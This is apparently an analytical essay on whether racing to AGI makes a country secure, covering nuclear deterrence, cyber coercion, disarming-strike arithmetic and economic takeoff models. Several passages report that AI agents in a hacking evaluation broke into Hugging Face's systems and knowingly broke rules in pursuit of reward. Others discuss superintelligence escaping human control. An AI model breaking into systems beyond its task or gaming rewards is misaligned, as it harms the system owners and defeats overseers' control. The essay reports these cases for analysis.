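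The other possibility is that AGI breaks deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The winner would soon be the only country with usable nuclear weapons, and it could demand tribute or annex territory. Other nuclear powers would probably see this coming and try to make their retaliation more certain. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, so an enemy might try to assassinate him with drones. To guard against this, the government could let more people give the order or build a "dead hand", a system that launches the missiles automatically unless someone keeps sending it a coded signal. A weaker state might try to deter everyone by hiding a stockpile of bombs and threatening to cause a nuclear winter by setting them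 off at home, which missile defenses could not prevent.

All these measures make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely, and such a war could also kill people in the country that wins the AGI race. That is why Goldstein and Salib think everyone is in danger if deterrence fails, whoever wins. They don't know whether it will fail. Nuclear weapons are simple and mostly cut off from computer networks, and submarines are hard to hear through churning seawater. But an AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

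The first half of this argument is stronger. The second half shows that winning would be dangerous, but a race advocate can reply that disarming a rival would still be better than being disarmed. This reply is weakest during the transition, when the losing side still has working missiles and knows it may soon lose them.

Deterrence could also fail for only one country. China has several hundred nuclear warheads and the United States has several thousand, so a rival with AGI might be able to disarm China but not the United States. In that case, the United States would lose influence abroad if it lost the race, while China might lose its independence. China would therefore have a stronger defensive reason to race.

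It is harder to say whether protecting allies counts as security. China would kill American soldiers if it attacked their bases in Japan, so an American nuclear threat on Japan's behalf is easier to believe than one on Ukraine's. Taiwan has neither American bases nor a defense treaty with the United States. If deterrence holds, an American who cares only about American territory has little reason to race, but an American who wants to protect Taiwan has much more reason to.

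### Cyberattack and other threats below the nuclear threshold

A rival could also harm the country itself without doing enough damage to justify a nuclear response. Goldstein and Salib say little about such harm, which is the main gap in their claim that the loser can still defend its territory.

Cyberattack is the most obvious method, and models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview can already find and combine software flaws. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Shutting down a power station takes more than breaking into its network, but a government that set out to attack foreign infrastructure could presumably run far more agents and give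 them better information.

Damaging a country is easier than making it obey. After Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn in 2007, weeks of cyberattacks, many of them from Russia, disrupted its banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia did not move the memorial back. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, but Ukraine made no visible concession. Neither attack came with a clear public demand, so they are imperfect tests of whether blackmail works.

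A cyber blackmailer has two problems. It has to prove that it can get into the victim's systems, and the proof may help the victim shut it out. It also has to say who it is, or at least who benefits from the demand, which gives up the deniability that makes cyberattacks attractive. AGI would reduce the first problem, because an attacker with a thousand separate ways in can reveal one and still have the others, but it would not do much about the second.

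A victim's nuclear weapons also limit how much a blackmailer can demand. The victim has reason to comply only if complying would hurt it less than refusing. But if the threatened harm is severe enough, nuclear retaliation becomes believable, so a careful blackmailer keeps its threats below that threshold and can't get any concession that would hurt the victim more than that. It could still win concessions on tariffs, sanctions or a distant territorial dispute, but not the government's surrender. This protection is imperfect because nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, and a blackmailer can make one small demand after another.

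Being behind in AI makes these attacks harder to stop, but slow repairs can matter as much. Suppose a rival uses its models to find a flaw in the software of a country's water system. The country finds the flaw with its own models six months later, and the water companies take another 12 months to install the repair. The rival has 18 months to attack. Catching up in AI would shorten this to 12 months, and so would installing repairs twice as fast. If the country were six months ahead, it would still be exposed for six months, because the rival would find the flaw halfway through the repairs. Winning the race therefore helps, but a country with old software and slow utilities could still be open to attack after winning.

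A rival with AGI might also try to persuade the public to give in. This isn't coercion, but a government needs public support to resist threats, and nuclear weapons don't protect that support.

### Staying even and following closely

A country that only wants to avoid coercion may not need to lead in AI. Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, wants the United States to stay even with its rivals. He would keep investing in AI, watch foreign programs closely, and prepare society to recover from attacks. He also wants the country to have many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence against it. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium".

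It is hard to know when two countries are even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A cautious government would want a lead as a margin for error, but two countries can't both be ahead. This is one form of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another.

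A country could instead accept second place and stay close behind the leader. A follower can copy what works and avoid the leader's accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that falls behind at first but manages the risks of AI better could finish ahead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise treats the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Being a few months late with the best model matters much less in such a marathon.

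Close following is safe only if the follower catches up before the leader can turn its advantage into a capability it can use. If a new missile defense takes three years to build, a follower seven months behind has more than two years to copy it or find a way around it. A hacking tool, however, may be ready as soon as the model is. Close following therefore protects better against weapons that take years to build than against cyberattack, unless the follower also hardens its computers. Close following also depends on the leader continuing to sell, publish or leak what it learns.

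### Hardening and the Rideout strategy

A country can make itself harder to attack whether or not it leads in AI. The political scientist James Fearon wrote an essay on nuclear weapons for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Rendall and colleagues report that he argues nuclear powers could use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Building more submarines, decoys and backup communications would be expensive but much safer than a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically. Protecting civilian infrastructure mostly means repairing software faster, keeping spare equipment and being able to run essential services by hand.

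Frelinger and Mueller, of the RAND Corporation, combine several of these ideas in "AGI Rideout", a strategy they published in April 2026. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then retaliating, so that nobody has to launch missiles on a warning that might be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI in a similar way, whoever gets it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as they appeared. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave later leaders with as many choices as possible.

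According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review, Frelinger and Mueller object that a sprint to AGI makes sense only if five things are true: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and the disruption to society is manageable. Even if each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five would be only about 33 percent. The strategy would also set up a new agency to respond to threats from AI and an intelligence center to watch how rivals use it.

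The reviewer sees a contradiction in the strategy, which assumes that one country probably can't tell when another is close to AGI, yet relies on an intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The objection is fair for hacking tools, which leave few traces before someone uses them, but weaker for missiles and drones, which a country has to test and build in large numbers. The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be cheap, since spreading out and protecting data centers costs money and may slow American research.

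The more serious worry is that surviving the arrival of a rival's AGI may not make a country secure. A country whose submarines survive a nuclear attack can still retaliate, because submarines don't become obsolete overnight. But if AGI keeps improving itself very quickly, the country's defenses might be out of date before it finishes building them.

### The case for restraint

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for seeking less from the AI competition. They say an AI gap between great powers matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security, by which they mean the security of the American homeland. They think nuclear deterrence protects the homeland and conclude that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat.

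Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to lead in AI, but for economic reasons. They say it should invest in data, computing power and cheap energy, accept that other centers of power will exist, and let Europe do more for its own defense. In their view, AI-enabled drones could replace some soldiers and allow a smaller defense budget. Lonergan and Jensen also prefer trade deals to economic coercion, partly because China could retaliate. By their figures, China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics, and processes 90 percent of rare earths.

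This argument is convincing about the survival of the United States but weak on its allies. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that the United States can't easily replace the advanced chips it gets from Taiwan. If a rival with better AI could win a war over Taiwan, a United States that had reduced its commitments in Asia might lose the chips its own AI depends on. The argument also relies on deterrence continuing to work. By Lonergan and Jensen's own test, a gap in AI would matter if it let a rival disarm the United States, so someone who expects AI to make that possible could accept their principle and still want to race.

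### Falling irrecoverably behind

Race advocates respond to proposals for parity, close following or restraint by arguing that a country that plans to stay a few months behind may one day be unable to catch up.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes how one country's lead in AI might become permanent. Companies earn more money by using better AI, then spend that money on improving it further. If this cycle runs fast enough in one country, the gap widens every year and the follower never catches up. It also describes another possible outcome, in which the gain is temporary because others soon match it.

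Suppose two economies start out equal, and AGI makes the leader's grow by 30 percent a year while the follower's grows by 5 percent. After ten years the leader's economy is about eight and a half times as large. But if the follower gets AGI one year late and then also grows by 30 percent a year, the leader stays only 24 percent ahead. Being late is therefore less dangerous than never reaching the same growth rate, which might happen if the leader controlled the supply of chips or kept its best methods secret. A one-year delay could still be dangerous if AI research sped up so much that the delay put the follower decades behind.

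Even a country that had fallen far behind economically might remain secure. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but it still has a nuclear deterrent. Russia's example is less reassuring for wider economic gaps, because a rich enough rival could afford ways of finding submarines and stopping missiles that nobody can afford today.

People's views on this question strongly affect what they want the government to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Wrongly believing that a loss would be irrecoverable could thus lead to serious mistakes, as could wrongly believing that there will always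 be time to catch up.

### Winning the race and losing control

Rendall and colleagues object that a country can beat every rival to AGI and still not be secure, because it may lose control of its own AI. They list three dangers in a race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or superintelligence could escape human control and take the dominant position that each country wanted for itself. The last would be a defeat for every country, including those that never took part.

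Rendall and colleagues think a race makes this more likely, because AGI is faster and easier to build if safety is ignored. Companies would have less time to learn how to make an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. Secrecy would make public debate and joint research harder, and frightened governments might accept dangers they would otherwise reject. They also cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The investigation is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which may have quite different faults. Rendall and colleagues accept that nobody can be very sure how large the risk is, but think it would be foolish to ignore it.

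Whether racing makes a country safer therefore depends on both the danger from its rivals and the risk of a disaster in which humans lose control of AI. Suppose a country that holds back has a 20 percent chance of falling under a rival's power and a 5 percent chance of suffering such a disaster. If racing changes these to 10 and 15 percent, the chance of one or the other is still 25 percent. Racing then benefits the country only if it considers losing control of AI less bad than falling under a rival's power.

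Aschenbrenner would answer that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also doubt that China would do nothing while America won. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States, and Americans would then be in danger from their own government even though they were safe from China.

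Some people don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence at present. If they are right, the defensive case for racing is weaker than it looks, and an American sprint could create the rival it was meant to guard against. But race advocates can reply that China may start later, and that holding back protects nobody if a less careful country then builds the same technology.

That reply has some force, and it also gives each country an interest in its rival's safety research. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for keeping AI under control, even without a wider agreement. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive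 action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

The comparison with permissive action links is imperfect because making an AI follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon, while a permissive action link doesn't make a bomb more destructive. If the United States shared methods for making AI reliable, it would reduce the danger that China loses control of its AI but might increase the danger that China uses it successfully.

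## What a secure nuclear deterrent prevents and what it leaves open

If a country that loses the AGI race still has nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, the winner can't conquer it or overthrow its government without risking its own cities.

The loser's secure nuclear deterrent would affect the four kinds of victory differently. The winner could keep a monopoly on AGI, since hardly any government would start a nuclear war merely because a rival had it. The winner could also delay the loser's AGI program, but not force a cap on it. It would lack the clear nuclear superiority that Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony requires. The loser would survive as a state but might not be able to protect its allies.

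### Why the stakes matter

In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. The same missiles protected both cities, but an American threat to retaliate was much easier to believe for an attack on New York than for one on Paris.

Suppose a state in a crisis can either give in, which leaves it with nothing, or stand firm. If it stands firm, it will either keep something worth *W* or, with probability *q*, end up in a nuclear war and lose *C*. Standing firm makes sense only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qC*, so the highest risk of war the state will accept is *W*/(*W* + *C*).

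Suppose two countries would each lose 99 units of value in a nuclear war. An attacker that wants an island worth 1 unit to it will accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent. If the island is worth 11 to the defender, the defender will accept up to 10 percent, so the attacker should back down first. If AI gives the attacker defenses that halve its losses, it will accept a risk of about 2 percent, which is still much less than the defender will. To match the defender, the attacker would have to cut its losses from 99 to 9.

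Nuclear weapons may also fail to deter an attack on territory that the defender doesn't value enough to use them. In 1982, Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands, which nuclear-armed Britain had held for generations. The Argentine government assumed, correctly, that Britain would not use nuclear weapons over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants. Argentina then refused Britain's demand to leave, and British troops had to retake the islands.

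James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea can compete in such a crisis despite having a tiny economy and 2 percent of China's population. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

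Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not help a country take territory by force from a well-armed nuclear power. In the past, such growth would have helped a country take territory. His comparison also implies a danger, because both sides may keep bidding when they care intensely about the same thing.

### How often nuclear threats have worked

Political scientists disagree about whether larger nuclear arsenals have helped states compel others. If they have, a lead in AI that weakened a rival's arsenal might help too.

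In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. Some demands came from several states, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent.

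This doesn't show that owning nuclear weapons makes threats less effective, because the difference was not statistically significant after Sechser and Fuhrmann took account of conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. But they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that a state that wants a city gains little by bombing it, and that using nuclear weapons would provoke a huge international backlash. They also argue that states making threats rarely have their own survival at stake, so their targets tend not to believe they would use nuclear weapons. In 1979, for example, Iran did not release the American embassy hostages when the United States threatened it.

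Nuclear powers seem, if anything, to have picked easier fights than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. However, one reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort the comparison in ways that are hard to correct.

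The bigger limitation for the AGI race is that most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of successes and failures include only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Three succeeded: the Soviet demand that Britain leave Suez in 1956, and American demands that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and stop building a submarine base there in 1970. American financial pressure probably had more to do with the British withdrawal than Soviet threats did.

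The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairs of opponents from 20 crises, all between states with nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In his theory, a state with more warheads expects to lose less in a nuclear war than its opponent would (a lower *C* in the calculation above), so it can run a higher risk. He thinks this matters even when both sides have secure deterrents.

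The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. A state can win a crisis after its threat has failed, or without making one. Many studies count the Gulf War as a victory for American coercion, although the ultimatum to Iraq failed. In 1964 Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that the database Kroenig used lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither superpower had threatened the other. They say about 85 percent of the crises in that database contain no coercive threat.

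In a blog post replying to an earlier version of their study, Kroenig (2013) attacked their data in turn. Hardly any variable in the data seemed to predict whether a threat would succeed, and some results suggested that weaker states were better at coercion than stronger ones. He took this as a sign that the data were flawed. He also thought they had ignored decades of work on brinkmanship, which explains how a state can make a nuclear threat believable by letting a crisis become more dangerous.

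Both criticisms have some force, but Kroenig's result seems the weaker of the two. His 52 pairs come from so few crises that judging a few winners differently could change the result. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed his data in *Survivability, Not Superiority* and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more of them. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent.

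In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Downes and Glaser object that neither side has mainly studied nuclear threats. Most of the cases are ordinary disputes in which one of the countries happened to own nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser count only demands backed by an open or implied nuclear threat, and find just ten since 1945. Three plausibly worked: the American threats against Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

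The successes against nuclear-armed opponents were modest. Kennedy got the Soviet missiles removed from Cuba, but in return he promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In 1969 the Soviet Union had a far larger nuclear arsenal than China, and its threats led China to negotiate. But China gave up no territory, and the island the two armies had fought over is Chinese today.

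Downes and Glaser also explain why the size of an arsenal may not predict who wins a crisis. A government that knows its opponent is stronger, and doesn't care much about the dispute, will usually avoid the crisis or give in early, so the weaker governments that remain are the determined ones. The exception is when a government doesn't know about its opponent's advantage, as when Japan went to war without knowing that the United States would have an atomic bomb.

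### What this means for a leader in AI

If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a leader in AI gains little from new ways to hurt its rivals, because it already has plenty, and gains more from new ways to take things from them. A threat to seize an island with drones is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city over it, and the target may give up the island if it expects to lose it anyway.

If Kroenig is right, the leader doesn't need a perfect disarming strike to get some leverage. Better missile defenses, or a better chance of destroying some of the rival's missiles on the ground, would let the leader run more risk in a crisis. But even in his theory, the rival can offset this advantage by caring more about the outcome.

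If Downes and Glaser are right, an AI weapon could be most useful for coercion when nobody expected it. AGI might produce many such surprises. But China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Japan could not do when the United States dropped atomic bombs on it in 1945. A surprise weapon that left their missiles working would frighten them less, and they would have some time to adapt once they knew about it.

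A leader could also take what it wants without making threats. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional coercion between nuclear powers, quotes Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief. In 2021 he warned that China could seize Taiwan with its local conventional forces and leave Taiwan's allies to decide whether reversing the conquest was worth the difficulty and risk. The allies would then have to compel China to leave, which is usually harder than deterring an invasion.

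Fearon accepts that AGI could help states seize territory. Better targeting might let China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan, and the first army to make good use of AGI might take disputed border territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But he guesses that AGI will favor defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire. He worries more about terrorists who use AGI to design diseases, and about propaganda that leaves a society unable to act together. A nuclear deterrent does little against either, since the people responsible may have no country to retaliate against.

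### How AI might disarm a rival

All of this assumes that the deterrent stays secure. Race advocates who expect total hegemony usually think AI will make the deterrent vulnerable. AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers so that the attacker could destroy them all at once, guide a missile defense good enough to stop any missiles that survived, block the launch orders, or do some combination of these.

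Fearon doubts that any of these would work reliably against a country that prepares for them. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody had tested together in a real attack. The defender could add decoys and deliver warheads in ways that a missile defense doesn't cover. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

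To protect launch orders, a country could isolate its command systems more thoroughly from other networks and use random codes printed on paper. An attack would probably disrupt these systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the missiles before the defender repaired them. Fearon admits that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat all these measures, though he says the country might then have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

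Fearon's argument is weaker for software attacks, which the defender might not detect in advance, than for sensors and interceptors that take years to build. He also assumes that governments will pay for countermeasures in time. He acknowledges that some countermeasures could themselves be dangerous, and that AGI could improve a first strike against a country that took none.

### How good a disarming strike would have to be

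China is the obvious case to calculate, because its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. Outside estimates put it at about 600 warheads in 2025, and it has been growing quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites estimates that the arsenal grew by 17 percent from January 2022 to January 2023.

Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 600 warheads, on the ground or in flight, and the outcomes are independent. On average, six warheads get through, and the chance that none does is 0.99^600, or about 0.24 percent. If the chance of stopping each warhead rises to 99.9 percent, the average falls to 0.6 and the chance that none gets through rises to about 55 percent. An attacker could reach 99.9 percent by destroying 99 percent of the warheads on the ground and shooting down 90 percent of the rest.

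A formula in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns these chances into a decision. Let *V* be what a completely successful strike is worth to the attacker, *p* the chance of complete success, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of carrying out the strike. Leaving the rival alone is worth zero. The strike is worthwhile only if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is greater than zero, so the prize *V* has to exceed

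(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

The table takes *I* as close to zero, since it would be small compared with the damage of a nuclear war.

| Targets | Chance of stopping each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | The prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 warheads | 99% | 6 | 0.24% | 415 × *D* |
| 600 warheads | 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% | 0.82 × *D* |
| 1,000 warheads | 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 23,000 × *D* |
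| 1,000 warheads | 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 × *D* |
| 200 launchers with three warheads each | 99% | 2 launchers | 13% | 6.5 × *D* |

In the first row, no sane government would attack, because the prize would have to be worth 415 times as much as avoiding the retaliation. In the second, a government would attack if it valued permanent world domination as highly as it feared the retaliation. The attacker's chance of stopping each warhead differs by less than one percentage point between the two rows.

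An attacker would find it very hard to know which row it was in. To be 95 percent sure that a method works at least 99.9 percent of the time, the attacker would need about 3,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. No country could run that many tests on another country's submarines. AGI could run simulations, but as Fearon points out, these depend on many assumptions that nobody can check in advance.

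The formula also treats a single surviving warhead as total failure. A ruthless government that expected six warheads to get through, but thought it would still dominate its rival, might instead weigh winning against the loss of perhaps six cities. In Delaney's terms, this government would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one. The 415 is right only for a government that believes any nuclear retaliation would outweigh winning.

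Independence is the least realistic assumption. Warheads share launchers and submarines, so an attacker has fewer targets to destroy than there are warheads. In the last row of the table, grouping the same 600 warheads on 200 launchers raises the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 0.24 percent to 13 percent. But if the attacker is wrong about what a type of submarine sounds like, the whole fleet may survive.

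Attacks on command systems are the case where the chances of stopping each warhead are least independent. Suppose a cyberattack has a 90 percent chance of blocking every launch order until the attacker has destroyed the missiles, and otherwise does nothing. Each warhead then has a 90 percent chance of being stopped, lower than in any row of the table. But the chance that none gets through is also 90 percent, so the prize needs to exceed only 0.11 × *D* to make attacking worthwhile. More warheads would not help the defender, but giving its submarines a separate way to receive orders would, because no single failure could then disable everything.

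### Does the AGI race lack a second strike?

Tan uses the nuclear formula mainly as a contrast. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In the AGI race, he argues, a worse potential catastrophe does not slow the racers, and "there is no credible threat of a second strike". In a shorter version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the logic of mutually assured destruction breaks down completely.

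In his model, two countries race to deploy AGI. Here *p* is the chance that the AI turns out to be safe, *V* is the value of safe AGI, and *I* is the cost of deploying it. *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. If the AI isn't safe, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The payoffs are:

- For the leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
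- For the follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), however large *D* is. But deploying AGI is better than having no AGI only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*p*). Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

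For example, let *I* be 1, *D* be 100, *p* be 90 percent and *S* be zero. If *V* is 5, the leader can expect to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, but each would rather be the leader than the follower. Both conditions hold for any *V* between about 1.1 and 12.2, and a larger *D* makes the range wider.

The claim about second strikes depends on *S* being close to zero. Tan assumes that the first country with safe AGI will dominate the other completely, both militarily and economically. This presupposes that the loser's nuclear weapons no longer deter the winner, which Fearon disputes. If they still do, the loser keeps its government and territory, and *S* is well above zero.

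A higher *S* would not end the race in this model, though. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize in the example, the point at which leading beats following would rise only from about 1.1 to 2.2. Tan calculates the share the loser must keep for countries to wait as long as would be best for both together, which is about 48 percent in this example. A secure deterrent alone would hardly guarantee that much, and countries could still race recklessly for economic gains or influence.

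The model also merges a country's decision whether to deploy AGI with the winner's later decision whether to use it to disarm its rival. The danger of an unsafe AI may cancel out in the first decision because both countries share it, but nuclear retaliation still counts in the second because the winner can avoid it by not attacking. Even with a 99 percent chance of stopping each Chinese warhead, an American government with AGI would need a prize worth 415 times the damage from retaliation to justify an attack.

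Retaliation could also affect the first decision. Tan shows that a penalty falling only on the leader raises the value at which countries deploy. His penalty is money that a developer would forfeit for deploying AGI without a safety certificate, but a rival's threat to retaliate could have the same effect. Assuming that the winner takes everything makes a nuclear threat more believable at the start, because a follower that stood to lose everything would have the strongest possible reason to carry it out. The follower would also still have all its missiles until the leader had built the means to disarm it. The main difficulty is that the follower might not notice the deployment in time, or might not be sure enough of its meaning to risk a nuclear war.

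Tan's comparison is also uneven because it assumes that if a country waits, its rival will wait too in the nuclear standoff, keeping the peace, but will deploy in the AGI race. If each nuclear power expected the other to strike as soon as it hesitated, striking first would look attractive too. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned attack. Tan deliberately chose his assumption about the AGI race to model one already under way. He notes that RAND researchers who modeled the earlier choice of whether to race found that restraint could be stable if the danger of unsafe AGI outweighed the advantage of being first.

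A nuclear deterrent does not protect a country from a rival's unsafe AI. China's missiles might stop an American government from using AGI to conquer China, but an American company could still lose control of its AGI by accident.

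## Which routes lead to which victory

A nuclear deterrent protects a country's own government and territory far better than it protects its allies, its exports or its claims to distant islands. A country that leads in AI but can't disarm its rival could still win some of these. It could fight better in places the rival won't risk its cities over, grow much richer, or supply the AI that other countries depend on.

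### Winning regional and proxy wars

Conventional superiority is the ability to win a war in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. AGI could contribute by piloting drones, finding targets, planning supplies and designing better weapons. As Goldstein and Salib argue, a leader with this advantage could win proxy wars and regional disputes but couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival.

Past wars show that a country can win something limited from a nuclear power if it stops early enough. In the 1980s the United States armed Afghan rebels against Soviet troops, although the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The Soviet army left in 1989 and its client government in Kabul fell three years later, but the Soviet Union lost none of its own territory in the war. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, India drove Pakistani troops out of mountain posts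 near Kargil, on its side of the line that divides Kashmir. The Indian government ordered its pilots not to cross that line.

The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would give an army as large an advantage as people expect. Capable enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would lose some battles. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that the French and British might have seen through in time to cut off the attackers. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. In Ukraine, both sides have answered better drones with jamming and nets. Whatever works best also becomes the enemy's main target, so an army with AGI would have to keep replacing its best machines, only as fast as its factories could build them.

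The number of weapons can matter more than their quality. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, an army's strength is proportional to the quality of its weapons but to the square of their number. An army outnumbered three to one therefore needs weapons nine times as effective to be equally strong. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, so an American lead in AI might have to make up for a Chinese lead in manufacturing.

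How quickly an army can use a new model also matters. Anthropic says a government could field a new targeting or drone-swarm capability "in weeks, not years". According to The Cipher Brief's article, the American military can take more than a year just to certify a model and its vendor. Both could be right, since an army may be able to update the software on its existing drones much faster than it can buy a new kind of drone.

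A RAND report, described in MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus defense. According to *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the report concludes that the advantage might go to the side that reorganizes its forces best, not the one with the cleverest algorithm. A lead in AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conventional superiority, though a large lead would probably help a great deal.

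### Outgrowing everyone else

A country with a much larger economy can buy more weapons, subsidize more allies and offer better terms to anyone who cooperates. It can also refuse to trade. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

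Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labor, which produces more output, and growth may keep getting faster. In Forethought's simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting size and *k* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the other starts with 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. The larger bloc has 69 percent after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 93 percent after sixteen. Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe the early part of the process. As Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* points out, the size of a takeoff also depends on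 investment and on whether land, energy or materials run short.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. The United States might get above half alone if AI raised its share as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

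A leader with more than half could also threaten to cut off trade. No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But the leader would still be ahead, and it would recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. Its partners might accept a worse deal to avoid the break.

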